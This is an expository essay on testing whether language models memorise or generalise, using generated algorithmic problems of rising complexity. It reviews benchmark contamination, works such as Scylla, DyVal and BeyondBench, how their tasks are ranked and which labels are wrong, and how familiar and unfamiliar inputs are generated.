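# Testing whether language models generalise or memorise, using freshly generated problems of rising algorithmic complexity

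## Memorisation, generalisation and the idea of the test

A large language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and in the process learns to answer questions, write code and do arithmetic. When it solves a problem, it may have worked out the answer, or the problem or one much like it may have appeared in its training data. One family of tests tries to distinguish these cases by generating new algorithmic problems for every run. Some problems are built from material that was probably common in the training data and others from material that was probably rare or absent, and the tester compares the model's accuracy on the two groups.

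In a task that programmers call three-sum, the solver is given a list of numbers and a target, and must find three numbers in the list that add up to the target. One instance, or concrete problem, might be the list 12, 47, 85, 31, 68, 54, 90, 23 with the target 122. The answer is 31, 68 and 23. Another might be the list 4127, 1863, 7350, 2648, 9015, 3472, 5781, 6294 with the target 11,116, where the answer is 1863, 3472 and 5781. Each list has eight numbers and therefore 56 possible triples, and someone who checks the sum of every triple against the target can treat both lists the same way.

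Suppose a model attempts a few hundred instances of each kind. If it solves 90% of both the two-digit and the four-digit lists, its success probably does not depend much on the numbers being familiar. If it solves 90% of the two-digit lists but only 40% of the four-digit ones, its success depends partly on the numbers being small and common. Memorisation is the obvious explanation, but a fully general procedure that occasionally makes mistakes would also score lower on the four-digit lists, because they have more columns to add.

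For these tests, memorisation is success that depends on having seen the same or closely similar material in training. Generalisation is success through a procedure that also works on inputs unlike those seen in training. Both definitions concern how a model reaches an answer, which cannot be determined from the answer alone. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK*, a survey of what language models memorise, that a correct response to a factual question could come from recall, reasoning or even a lucky invention.

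### Why a fixed set of questions cannot settle it

Most published scores come from static benchmarks, which are fixed, public sets of questions with known answers. Developers train models on text from across the internet, where these questions also appear, so the training data may include them. Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close variants, in a model's training data. In *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) separate exact contamination, where a question appears word for word, from syntactic contamination, where it appears with different punctuation, synonyms or phrasing. They count both as contamination but acknowledge that researchers dispute the syntactic kind, because a model that correctly answers a reworded question may be either recalling or reasoning.

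There is good reason to doubt that deleting the test questions from a model's training data makes its score trustworthy. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data, for semantic duplicates, which are items that look different from a test question but teach a solution that is enough to answer it. They searched all of the later-stage training data and a 1% sample of the rest. Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems they took from the programming-contest site CodeForces. The best single standard filter removed only 6.5% of the duplicates.

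Their training experiments are more troubling. They trained the model on rewritten versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles in story form, and tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the half for which the model had seen no duplicates. So a model can answer a question correctly because it trained on similar questions, even if the training data contains no duplicate of that question. It is harder to say whether the model learned something narrow or broad. It didn't improve on a separate set of detective puzzles, but it had scored near chance there before training, and the gains on the Python exercises did carry over to a second coding benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues call the scores confounded, which seems right, and explicitly decline to call them illusory.

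A generator solves part of this problem. It is a program that produces new problems of one task from chosen settings and a random seed, and it is paired with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Together they can supply any number of unpublished questions, but the task, its wording and the method of solution stay the same, and the numbers may come from a range the model has seen many times. Chen and colleagues add that separate runs of a generator can overlap, and that a carelessly written one can produce harder problems than the originals, so that a fall in accuracy reflects difficulty rather than lost familiarity. Developers can also train models on the output of a public generator, which brings back contamination in a new form.

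### Four things people call memorisation

In the plainest sense of memorisation, the model has seen this exact list with this target and reproduces the answer. A simple count nearly rules this out for lists of ten numbers from 0 to 99. With 100 choices for each of ten positions, there are 10²⁰ ordered lists. Spiesberger and colleagues mention training runs of 30 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Even if every token were a complete list, the training data would cover less than one list in three million.

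The figure of 10²⁰ lists overstates the number of distinct problems, because order makes no difference to a sum. Ignoring order leaves about 4 × 10¹³ lists, or only about 4.4 million if each list has four numbers. Exact recall remains very unlikely for the longer lists, because real training data does not consist of number lists, but a tester who uses very short lists should not rely on the number of possible lists to rule it out.

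People also speak of memorising a solution template, a stock routine that the model applies to a recognisable kind of question. For example, a model learns the standard solution to three-sum from the many programming tutorials that include it. This kind of memorisation is hard to separate from generalisation. Someone who has learned long division by heart has memorised a procedure, but can also use it to divide numbers that nobody has divided before. Hartmann and colleagues list algorithms among the things a model can memorise, count this among the useful kinds of memorisation, and acknowledge that nobody has drawn a clear line between memorising and generalising. By the definitions above, a template that works for any numbers generalises across numbers, though it may fail as soon as the rules of the task change.

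A model can also memorise facts smaller than a whole problem. One that has not memorised a given list may still have memorised that 31 + 68 = 99, because that sum appeared many times in its training data. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, few enough for the training data to contain every sum, but there are 100 million for numbers from 0 to 9,999. A new list of two-digit numbers can therefore consist entirely of steps the model has memorised. Testers can use four-digit numbers to make this less likely, since new problems alone do not rule it out.

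Finally, models can form habits tied to frequent inputs. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, tried to measure these directly. They counted how often related phrases from a question and its answer occurred together in the training documents of Pythia, a family of open models. They then checked whether the models gave higher probability to the more frequent pairings. They call this correlation distributional memorisation. It was strongest for trivia questions, weaker for a broad exam of school and professional subjects, and insignificant for translation. It increased with model size only for trivia.

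That fits the common intuition that recalling facts takes memory and reasoning takes a method, but the evidence on reasoning is weak. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the grade-school mathematics problems in the study, so for that task the finding comes from models that mostly fail. Wang and colleagues also define generalisation simply as the opposite of their correlation, but a model can depart from the statistics of its training data without following a sound procedure.

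### What counts as unfamiliar

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it resembles the inputs a model is assumed or known to have trained on. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs from them in a stated respect, such as number range, size or rule. Stating the respect matters because researchers use the OOD label for three quite different changes.

In the opening example, each list still has eight numbers, but the numbers are larger and rarer. A tester could instead keep the numbers small and lengthen the list from eight to forty, which raises the number of triples from 56 to 9,880, to test whether a model can keep a procedure going for longer. The tester could also change the rules, for instance by asking for three numbers that add up to the target in base 9. A model might pass any one of these tests and fail the other two, so readers learn very little from the statement that a model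 "fails out of distribution" unless they know what changed.

The best-known study of changed rules is *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). It pairs eleven ordinary tasks with "counterfactual" versions, which need the same reasoning but change one background assumption. One swaps the knights and bishops in chess, and another has the programming language Python count list positions from one instead of zero. The cleanest task is arithmetic in base 9, which uses the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine, so 27 + 45 is 73 instead of 72. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, worked step by step through 1,000 two-digit additions and got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9.

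Misunderstanding base 9 can account for only part of the 60-point drop. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the number that follows a given one in base 9, which requires little more than the carrying rule, it answered correctly 90% of the time. The results in other bases suggest that familiarity matters. GPT-4 scored 74.0% in base 16 and 60.2% in base 8, both of which programmers use, but 56.5% in base 11, which hardly anybody uses. Its score was lowest in base 9, even though 9 is closer to 10 than 8 or 16 is.

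There are two reasons for caution. First, sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, so the changed task may be a little harder, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Second, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4% when they put sixteen worked examples in the prompt. They stress that a gap remained, but it seems at least as notable that the gap fell from 60 points to about 11 with no further training. This suggests that the model had most of a general procedure but did not reliably use it. Their figures illustrate well their conclusion that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum.

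### Counting steps

These tests also need a way to rank tasks by difficulty. Most use time complexity, a measure from computer science that describes how the number of steps in a procedure grows as the input gets longer. For a list of length N, one can work it out by counting the steps in terms of N.

Finding the largest of eight numbers takes seven comparisons, one between each number after the first and the largest so far. Finding two numbers that add up to a target by trying every pair takes up to 28 checks. Finding a group of any size that adds up to the target may require trying every possible group. Each number is either in the group or out of it, so there are 2⁸, or 256, groups. If the list doubles to sixteen numbers, the three counts rise to 15, 120 and 65,536.

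| Procedure | Steps for 8 numbers | Steps for 16 numbers | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest number | 7 | 15 | N |
| Try every pair | 28 | 120 | N² |
| Try every triple | 56 | 560 | N³ |
| Try every group | 256 | 65,536 | 2^N |

Computer scientists write these as O(N), O(N²), O(N³) and O(2^N). The O means that they keep only the fastest-growing term and ignore constant factors. For example, the exact number of pairs is N(N − 1)/2, but N² describes its growth well enough for long lists. The notation describes a particular procedure, and the same task can have both slow and fast procedures.

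### Where the method comes from

Within a year of the counterfactual study, three other projects had built most of the machinery. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DyVal*, generated arithmetic, logic and path-finding problems from random graphs, that is, from networks of linked items in which each item's value depends on others. The tester sets the depth and width of the network and thereby the difficulty. In a typical arithmetic problem, seven operations with six options each sit on top of eight numbers with ten options each, which gives 6⁷ × 10⁸, or about 28 trillion, possible problems. (Zhu and colleagues put the chance of an exact repeat at around 10⁻¹⁵. Their formula gives 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the difference hardly matters.)

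Fan, Hua and colleagues (2023), in *NPHardEval*, sorted nine tasks by complexity class. A computer can solve three of them in polynomial time (N, N², N³ and so on). The other six are three NP-complete and three NP-hard tasks, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. Each task had 100 questions spread over ten levels of difficulty, and the plan was to replace the questions every month. Higher levels used larger problems, so graph colouring went from 6 points and 6 links to 15 points and 24 links. Average accuracy, with extra weight for the harder levels, was 0.24 on the polynomial tasks, 0.25 on the NP-complete ones and 0.02 on the NP-hard ones. Complexity class was evidently a loose guide to what models found difficult. Two of the three NP-complete tasks ask only for a yes or a no, so a model can often get the right answer by guessing.

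*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (Markeeva, McLeish and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on textbook algorithms. It builds on the generator described in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022), which covers thirty procedures from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* and leaves out NP-hard tasks so that correct answers stay easy to compute. Markeeva and colleagues define reasoning as "a robust procedure for solving instances of a problem", which is close to generalisation as defined above. Because it is hardly possible to construct an input that is OOD in every respect for a model trained on much of the internet, they trained a small model on problems of chosen sizes and tested it on fresh problems of other sizes. The model performed poorly on problems larger than any in its training data.

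*Quantifying Generalization Complexity for Large Language Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) draws on all of these for Scylla, the fullest version of the test so far, and sets out four requirements. First, the complexity of the tasks must be scalable without making the inputs longer, because models do worse on long inputs anyway and a tester could not otherwise tell which of the two caused a drop in performance. DyVal and NPHardEval fall short of this requirement. Second, problems must be generated at the time of the test, to keep exact copies out of the training data. Third, tasks must need little background knowledge, so that a model does not fail merely because it lacks a fact. The guitar chord and chess opening tasks in the study by Wu and colleagues are weak on this point. Fourth, the test must be memorisation-aware, meaning that it separates problems likely to be familiar to a model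 from those that are not.

In their own comparison of these benchmarks, Qi and colleagues give only Scylla full marks on all of this, and give CLRS-Text half marks for awareness of memorisation. The half mark looks harsh, because Markeeva and her co-workers chose the problem sizes their model trained on and so knew which ones it had seen. Scylla gives up that certainty so that it can test any model through its public interface. It prompts the model to write sample inputs and treats the numbers in them as the familiar ones.

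## Choosing tasks and ranking them by algorithmic complexity

A model may apply a general procedure to easy tasks but fail to apply one to hard tasks, so comparing familiar with unfamiliar inputs requires tasks of several difficulties. Qi and colleagues grade the tasks in Scylla by time complexity. They treat a language model as a machine that carries out algorithms and expect accuracy to fall as the algorithms take more steps. They group their 17 "anchor" tasks into five levels.

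| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| N | Find the smallest number; find the largest; find the most frequent (the mode) |
| N to N² | Find the k-th largest number; two-sum; sort the list; remove duplicates |
| N² to N³ | Three-sum, with an exact target, a target range, or any multiple of ten as the target |
| N³ to N⁴ | Four-sum, with the same three kinds of target |
| 2^N | Subset sum (a group of any size), with the same three kinds of target; the travelling salesman problem |

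In the travelling salesman problem, the solver gets a table of distances between cities and must find the shortest round trip that visits each city once.

Most levels are ranges because most tasks have a slow method and a fast one. For two-sum, a program can try every pair, which takes about N² steps. It can also take about N steps by going through the list once, putting each number in a hash table (which can be searched in a single step) and looking up the number that would complete the target.

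Qi and colleagues chose tasks by two criteria. The methods for solving a task had to fall within one complexity level or two neighbouring ones, and the task could require only adding and comparing whole numbers. They left out matrix multiplication, for instance, because it involves specific mathematical concepts.

All five levels use short lists, mostly of 4 to 16 numbers, so that a fall in accuracy does not come from longer inputs. But this controls length only loosely, because the lengths come from sample inputs that the tested model writes separately for each task, and nothing forces them to match. In Qi and colleagues' printed examples, the list for finding a maximum has five numbers and the list for subset sum within a range has thirteen. The travelling salesman example has only five cities, but its distance table has 25 entries. A replication would be easier to interpret if it reported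 the average input length for each task.

Changing the task changes the operations required and the length of the answer, as well as the number of steps. A model can find a maximum by comparing numbers, and its answer is a single number. For four-sum it also has to add, and all four numbers in its answer must be right.

### Other ways to make problems harder

An alternative is to keep the same task and enlarge the problem. In *NPHardEval*, the higher levels of the list tasks have longer lists and a wider range of numbers. Raising the level therefore adds steps to the procedure, lengthens the prompt and makes the numbers less familiar, all at the same time. This is a particular problem in a test of memorisation, where the tester wants to vary difficulty and familiarity separately.

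*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) also relies mainly on size, in 400 generators built for training models, but it orders the levels more rigorously. In each generator, solving a harder problem must include solving an easier one. For example, if a number smaller than all the others is added to the front of a list of N numbers, sorting the new list of N + 1 numbers also sorts the old one. The order of the levels is therefore provable, unlike in Scylla. It holds only within one task, though, so level 5 in sorting and level 5 in integration need not be equally hard. The prompt also still grows with the level.

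Problem size has at least two parts, the length of the input and the length of the answer. *DARG* (2024) tested models on a task in which they must supply the closing brackets missing from the end of a sequence. When the given part grew to 4 and 8 units, the accuracy of GPT-4 and Mixtral 8×22B rose, while other models got worse. At 16 and 32 units, every model's accuracy fell. Lengthening the part that the model had to produce lowered accuracy for almost all of them. Testers who want to control length should therefore control the length of the answer too. Scylla's answers range from one number to a whole sorted list.

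In DyVal, Zhu and colleagues make problems harder by changing their structure. Their tree-shaped problems have d layers, and each operation combines w values, so a problem contains w^(d−1) starting values and (w^(d−1) − 1)/(w − 1) operations. The four difficulty levels have depths and widths (d, w) of (2, 2), (3, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 2), giving 3, 7, 13 and 15 items (starting values plus operations). The prompt describes each item separately, so it grows roughly fivefold from the first level to the last. When Zhu and colleagues varied the settings separately for GPT-3.5-Turbo, increasing depth hurt performance most, but a deeper tree of the same width also has more items. One could separate the effects of depth and size by arranging the same eight numbers and seven operations either as a balanced tree with four layers or as a chain with eight.

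*In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* applies a similar idea to finding routes on grid maps.

In this 2026 study, the researchers note that a large map can contain the same maze as a small one, padded with empty cells, so map size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. They therefore also vary the distance from start to goal while keeping the map at 10 × 10, and build separate test sets for routes with more turns. If a map has several shortest routes, they count the turns in the simplest one.

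Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, want a definition that does not depend on length at all. They call a problem "complexity out-of-distribution" if its solution is more complex than that of any problem in the training data. Their formal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. If x is a problem and y its answer, K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y. The test problem must then satisfy

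K(y_test | x_test) > max K(y_train | x_train),

where the maximum runs over all the training problems.

Ranking problems by algorithmic complexity (K) helps where length is a poor guide to difficulty. A long row of identical letters is easy, for example, while a short logic puzzle may be hard. But no program can compute K in general, as Samiei and colleagues acknowledge, so in practice they count the steps in a solution. They illustrate this with two school mathematics problems, one with two operations and one with eight. The second is also about 50% longer, so the example doesn't separate complexity from length.

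A more serious problem is that, under the formal definition, long lists are hardly more complex than short ones, although they take far more steps. One short program can sort eight numbers or eight million, so K(y | x) for sorting can never exceed the length of that program. The same is true of subset sum, where a few lines of code can try every group. Samiei and colleagues treat 47 × 89 as more complex than 3 × 4, which makes sense only if complexity is measured in steps. It would be better to define the scale by steps from the start and to state which operations count as one step.

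Their definition also requires knowing what was hardest in the training data. *OMEGA* (2025) addresses this by including some training in the experiment. For each type of mathematics problem, it sets a cutoff on a complexity measure suited to that type, trains the model on problems up to the cutoff and tests it on harder ones. This works only for models that the tester can train, and the model's earlier training may have included harder problems.

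*AlgBench* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) groups problems by the idea behind the algorithm. Experienced competitive programmers wrote more than 3,000 problems for it, covering 27 algorithms. DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale scored 92% on algorithms without optimisation, a group that includes brute-force search, but only 49% on a group that includes dynamic programming, which builds an answer from stored answers to smaller problems. Programmers often use dynamic programming because it takes fewer steps than brute force, so a faster algorithm can evidently be harder for a model. However, the groups contain different problems, so they may differ in more than the idea behind the algorithm.

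### Checking Scylla's labels

Several of Scylla's labels misstate the algorithmic complexity of their tasks. For four-sum, Qi and colleagues say the fastest method takes about N³ steps, trying every triple and looking up the fourth number. A program can be faster if it stores the sums of pairs. In Qi and colleagues' example, the numbers are 4, 9, 16, 23, 28 and 33, and the target is 62. The pair 4 and 9 adds up to 13, which leaves 49, and the stored sums include 16 + 33 = 49. There are about N²/2 pairs, and each needs one look-up, provided the program stores pairs in an order that stops it from using a number twice. Four-sum therefore takes about N² steps, the same as the fastest method for three-sum.

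Qi and colleagues rely on hash tables for the lower ends of their ranges for two-sum and three-sum. If hash tables were excluded because a model writing out its reasoning has none, those lower ends would have to be dropped too. Qi and colleagues are also inconsistent at the bottom of the scale. They put finding the mode at N and removing duplicates at N to N², although either task can be done with a hash table or by comparing every number with every other.

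The multiple-of-ten tasks are much easier than they are labelled, because only last digits matter. For three-sum, a program can count how many numbers end in each digit, then check the 22 combinations of three digits that add up to a multiple of ten, such as 1, 2 and 7. The number of combinations doesn't depend on the length of the list, so the method takes linear time. The same approach works for groups of four.

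To find a subset whose sum is a multiple of ten, one can add the numbers in order and watch the last digit of the running total. The numbers so far are an answer if the total ends in 0, and if two totals end in the same digit, the numbers added between them are an answer. One of these must happen within ten numbers, because ten totals cannot all end in different non-zero digits. For shorter lists, a program can track which last digits the subset sums can have, in about 10N steps. Scylla places this task in its 2^N level, yet in its printed example, 2, 8, 18, 28, 38 and 48, the first two numbers add up to 10.

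Subset sum with an exact target is harder, but dynamic programming helps when the target is small. The program makes a table of totals from 0 to the target T, then takes the numbers one at a time and marks the totals it can reach. This takes about N × T steps for N numbers. With a target of 240, sixteen numbers take 3,840 steps, while brute force has 65,535 non-empty groups to check. Nine numbers take 2,160 steps but form only 511 groups, so brute force is quicker. If the numbers and the target are a hundred times larger, the table is a hundred times longer, and brute force is quicker for sixteen numbers too.

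The number range also affects how many correct answers a problem has. Sixteen numbers below 100 add up to at most 1,584, so the 65,535 groups share at most 1,585 totals, an average of at least 41 groups per total. With numbers up to 9,999, there are more possible totals than groups. A long list of familiar numbers may therefore have dozens of correct answers while an unfamiliar one has only one, so a model could do better on the familiar list without remembering anything.

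Qi and colleagues describe solving the travelling salesman problem by listing every route, but the 2^N label is too low for that method. From a fixed starting city there are (N − 1)! routes, or half as many if one ignores direction. For ten cities, the halved count is 181,440, while 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Dynamic programming takes about N² × 2^N steps, or 102,400 for ten cities.

### Short lists change the order

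Time complexity describes how running time grows with list length, but Scylla's lists are short. So it is more useful to compare tasks by the number of candidates a brute-force solver would have to consider.

| Numbers or cities | Pairs | Triples | Quadruples | Non-empty subsets | Round trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 3 |
| 6 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 63 | 60 |
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 70 | 255 | 2,520 |
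| 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 | 1,023 | 181,440 |
| 16 | 120 | 560 | 1,820 | 65,535 | about 6.5 × 10¹¹ |

In a list of four numbers, three-sum has four candidate triples and four-sum has one candidate quadruple, the entire list. For a list of N numbers, the number of quadruples divided by the number of triples is (N − 3)/4. Four-sum has fewer candidates than three-sum for lists of up to six numbers, the same number for seven, and more from eight onwards. At ten numbers it has 1.75 times as many, although N⁴ is ten times N³.

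A task's difficulty depends as much on the number of correct answers as on the number of candidates. In a list of eight numbers with random last digits, about one group in ten adds up to a multiple of ten, so finding one by trying groups at random takes roughly nine or ten attempts on average, whether the groups are triples, quadruples or subsets of any size. An exact three-sum problem with eight numbers and one solution takes 28.5 attempts on average. By this measure, it is about three times as hard as a subset-sum task that Scylla places two levels above it.

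Like Scylla, *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) mislabels some tasks. It classes all ten of its hardest tasks as NP-complete, including matrix-chain multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi. Matrix-chain multiplication means finding the order of multiplying a row of matrices that needs the fewest scalar multiplications. Dynamic programming does this in about N³ steps for N matrices, and *BeyondBench* uses it to check the answers. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, does take 2^N − 1 moves for N discs, or 255 moves for eight. But a simple recursive rule gives every move, so the solver has to write a long answer but doesn't have to search for it.

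A different problem with their middle group, labelled from 2^N to N!, is that they justify its difficulty partly by how fast the numbers in a sequence grow. Fast growth doesn't necessarily make the next number hard to find. The Fibonacci numbers grow exponentially, but finding the next one takes a single addition.

### Inferring the algorithm from the accuracy

Scylla also has three "probe" tasks, each of which can be solved by algorithms of very different speeds. Qi and colleagues use them to infer which kind of algorithm a model uses. The tasks are to find the longest increasing subsequence (the longest rising list that deleting numbers can leave), the longest unbroken stretch that two lists share, and the longest set of consecutive whole numbers in a list.

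They tried this on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For each model, they plotted accuracy on unfamiliar inputs against the complexity of the anchor tasks. They then measured the model's accuracy on a probe task, found the point on the curve with the same accuracy, and took the complexity there to be that of the model's algorithm. For the shared-stretch task, the estimate was between N and N² for both models. For the other two tasks, it was about N² for one model and between N² and N³ for the other.

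The inference is very weak. It assumes that accuracy depends only on the complexity of the algorithm, but a model using a fast algorithm can score the same as one using a slow algorithm if it makes more errors per step. The probe tasks mostly need comparisons, while the upper part of the curve comes from tasks that need addition. The curve also depends on the labels of the anchor tasks, which are doubtful.

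The same work contains direct evidence against it. Qi and colleagues print two correct solutions to increasing-subsequence problems. Llama-3.1-405B built dynamic-programming tables, while OpenAI's o1-mini scanned the list and revised its choice when the order broke. Checking only whether the answers were correct would not have distinguished the two methods.

The limits they give for the shared-stretch task are also questionable. They reach an upper limit of 2^N by assuming the model ignores the rule that the stretch must be unbroken. For example, a list of eight numbers has 255 non-empty subsets but only 36 unbroken stretches. The dynamic-programming method they describe for this task solves a different one, in which the shared numbers may have gaps between them.

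Reading the model's working is more informative, but the model doesn't always show any. For about 35 of 256 unfamiliar subset-sum problems, o1-mini gave a correct answer with almost no explanation. A tester could also lengthen the lists and see how quickly accuracy falls. Going from eight numbers to sixteen multiplies the work of trying every subset by about 257, but the work of an N log N method by only about 2.7. This evidence would still be indirect, and longer lists would bring back the problem of input length, but the results would at least depend on how the algorithms differ.

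### Ordering tasks by measurement

The best defence of Scylla's levels is that they only need to rank tasks by practical difficulty. Nobody expects a language model to run the fastest known algorithm, and the scores of most of the 28 models that Qi and colleagues tested broadly fall as the level rises. If the order is right, researchers can still look for the level where the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is largest.

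This defence is reasonable, but a tester who relies on it can say only that a model struggles with a certain group of tasks, not that it struggles with algorithms that take N³ steps. It also leaves the order of tasks within each level unexamined. An average over exact four-sum and four-sum with a multiple of ten combines a fairly hard search with an easy one, and the position of the largest gap may depend on the mixture.

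The tester can check the order in two ways. The first is to count operations for each instance. The tester writes one or more plain procedures for every task, with a counter for additions, comparisons and look-ups, and runs each procedure on the generated problems until it finds a correct answer. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs need separate counts, because a different number range can change how many steps a procedure takes and how many correct answers a problem has.

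The tester should also calibrate the scale on measured accuracy. Several reference models attempt familiar instances of every task, with lists of matched length, and the tester ranks the tasks by average accuracy. The reference models should not be the models under evaluation, or the tester will be fitting the scale to the results it is meant to explain. If the ranking is stable across reference models and agrees with the operation counts, the tester can fairly call the scale one of complexity. If the ranking disagrees with the operation counts, it still works as a scale of difficulty, and the tester should move the tasks that are out of place. In Scylla, the three multiple-of-ten tasks would be the first to check.

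## Generating fresh problems, familiar and unfamiliar

After choosing the tasks, a tester needs a generator and a verifier for each one. Zeng and colleagues built all their training problems on the same three-part plan, (I, P, R). I is a template, the wording that stays the same in every problem of a task, and P is a sampler, which chooses the details that fill the gaps in the template. Together they make up the generator. R is the verifier.

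For three-sum, the template might be a request for three numbers in a list that add up to a target. The sampler takes a list length, a number range and a random seed, draws the numbers, picks three of them and sets the target to their sum. The verifier checks that the answer has exactly three numbers, that all of them come from the list, that none appears more often than in the list, and that they add up to the target. If it checked only the sum, it would accept the target followed by two zeros, even if those numbers weren't in the list.

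This sampler generates the answer before the problem, so every problem has a solution and the tester never has to search for it. Zeng and colleagues often do the same for tasks that are slow to solve. In one, the model must find a path through a network that visits every point exactly once. The sampler puts the points in a random order, links each to the next, and adds more links at random. For Sudoku, it starts from a completed grid and blanks out cells. For integration, it generates a random function and gives the model only its derivative, and the verifier checks the model's answer by differentiating it.

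A planted solution may not be the only one. Blanking cells at random can leave a Sudoku with several valid completions, so the Sudoku verifier checks answers against the rules of the puzzle, not the original grid. Zeng and colleagues also give partial credit on some tasks, which helps in training but not in a test. A model that puts nine of ten numbers in the right place on a sorting task earns 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and an unreadable answer earns −1. A tester should mark answers right or wrong and count unreadable ones separately, so that formatting errors in long numbers aren't counted as reasoning errors.

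In BeyondBench, Srivastava and colleagues use solvers to look for every solution to a constraint puzzle before they give it to a model. They accept any of the solutions as correct and drop puzzles that have none. They say that this checking takes only polynomial time. That is true of checking one answer, but listing all the answers can take much longer, because their number can grow very fast. There are 92 ways to place eight queens on an 8 × 8 chessboard so that none attacks another, and 14,200 ways to place twelve on a 12 × 12 board. The verifier can mark an answer without the full list, but the number of solutions is worth recording because it affects how easily a model can find one by luck.

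### How likely is a repeat?

Srivastava and colleagues also bound the chance that a generated problem already appears in a model's training data. They put the number of combinations of settings and seeds above 10¹⁵ for every task, and assume that the training corpus contains fewer than 10¹² problems. The chance that a new problem matches one of them is then below 10¹² / 10¹⁵, or 1 in 1,000.

This bound covers a single test problem. For n test problems, N training problems and M possible problems, the paper's appendix gives the chance of at least one repeat as about 1 − e^(−nN/M). With N/M at 1 in 1,000, that is 23% for 256 test problems and 63% for 1,000. But on average only one test problem in 1,000 is a repeat, which can raise a model's accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The assumed corpus is also very pessimistic, since no real one contains a trillion three-sum lists.

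A more serious weakness is that the number of seeds can exceed the number of distinct problems. A program that can write only 100 different puzzles will still write only 100 if given 10¹⁵ seeds. For Boolean satisfiability and the queens puzzle, Srivastava and colleagues' own figure is only 10¹² instances, at which the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing.

The reported count of more than 10¹⁸ Tower of Hanoi problems looks wrong. It is based on 3 to 12 discs, random starting positions and peg labels drawn from 26 characters. With three pegs, n discs have 3ⁿ starting positions, because each disc can start on any peg and the order of the discs on a peg is fixed. That gives 797,148 starting positions in total for 3 to 12 discs. There are 15,600 ways to label the pegs with different letters, which brings the total to about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ problems, though changing the labels doesn't change the puzzle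 itself.

The simple bound also treats every problem as equally likely to appear in training, although textbooks and tutorials reuse the same few examples. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that popular items, duplicates and paraphrases raise the risk. They say the bound covers only exact repeats, and they count learning a strategy from similar problems as genuine learning. But testers would miss a strategy that works only for small numbers unless they also varied how familiar the inputs are.

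### Asking the model for familiar inputs

Scylla's familiar inputs come from the tested model itself. For each task and each model, Qi and colleagues work through these steps:

1. They prompt the model to "Randomly generate number lists as test inputs for testing a program" that performs the task. The prompt includes a description of the task, forbids code and answers, and requires non-negative whole numbers in lists that are "not empty and not too long".
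2. They collect at least 10,000 lists, containing about 100,000 numbers. These lists are the ID problems.
3. They take the whole numbers from 0 to 9,999 and remove every number the model wrote. What remains is the pool of OOD numbers.
4. They draw numbers from this pool and arrange them in lists with the same lengths as the ID lists.
5. They discard invalid and duplicate problems, and keep 256 ID and 256 OOD problems.

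The models mostly wrote numbers below 100, so nearly all the OOD numbers have three or four digits.

Qi and colleagues don't explain how they set the targets, but they probably choose a subset first and use its sum as the target. One of their printed OOD problems asks for a subset of 4331, 7679, 6499, 6300, 1993, 4301 and 7760 that adds up to 18,304. These seven numbers have 127 non-empty subsets and add up to 38,863, so a whole number chosen at random up to that total would equal the sum of a subset less than 0.4% of the time.

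The procedure assumes that the numbers a model writes on request reflect the numbers it trained on, but there is good evidence that they often don't. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the exact probability that models give to each whole number when asked for a random one. Ansari compared 15 pairs of models, each made up of a base version, which has only learned to predict text, and a version further trained to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned version was further from an even spread in every pair. For numbers from 1 to 30, the distance rose from 0.135 to 0.966 in one of Google's Gemma models, where 0 is perfectly even and the maximum is just under 1.

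Leaving out the ends of each range, Ansari found that the base models gave multiples of ten between 0.92 and 1.12 times their fair share of the probability, while the tuned models gave them between 0 and 0.12 times. Both versions learned from the same original text, so a tuned model can avoid writing 20 or 50 even though it has seen those numbers constantly. This is especially relevant to Qi and colleagues' study, because nearly all of its 28 models are instruction-tuned.

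This bias probably has a limited effect on Scylla. Qi and colleagues remove a number from the OOD pool if the model writes it even once, and a model that writes 100,000 numbers has many chances to write 20. The drawback is that a number the model wrote once is treated as no less familiar than one it wrote thousands of times.

How the model is asked also makes a large difference. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of the calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of the calls. In a separate experiment, they described a distribution to the model, such as 70% A and 30% B. When each call produced one answer, the answers were on average 0.52 away from the stated distribution, on the same kind of scale as Ansari's.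 When the model wrote a whole list of examples in a single reply, the distance was only 0.03.

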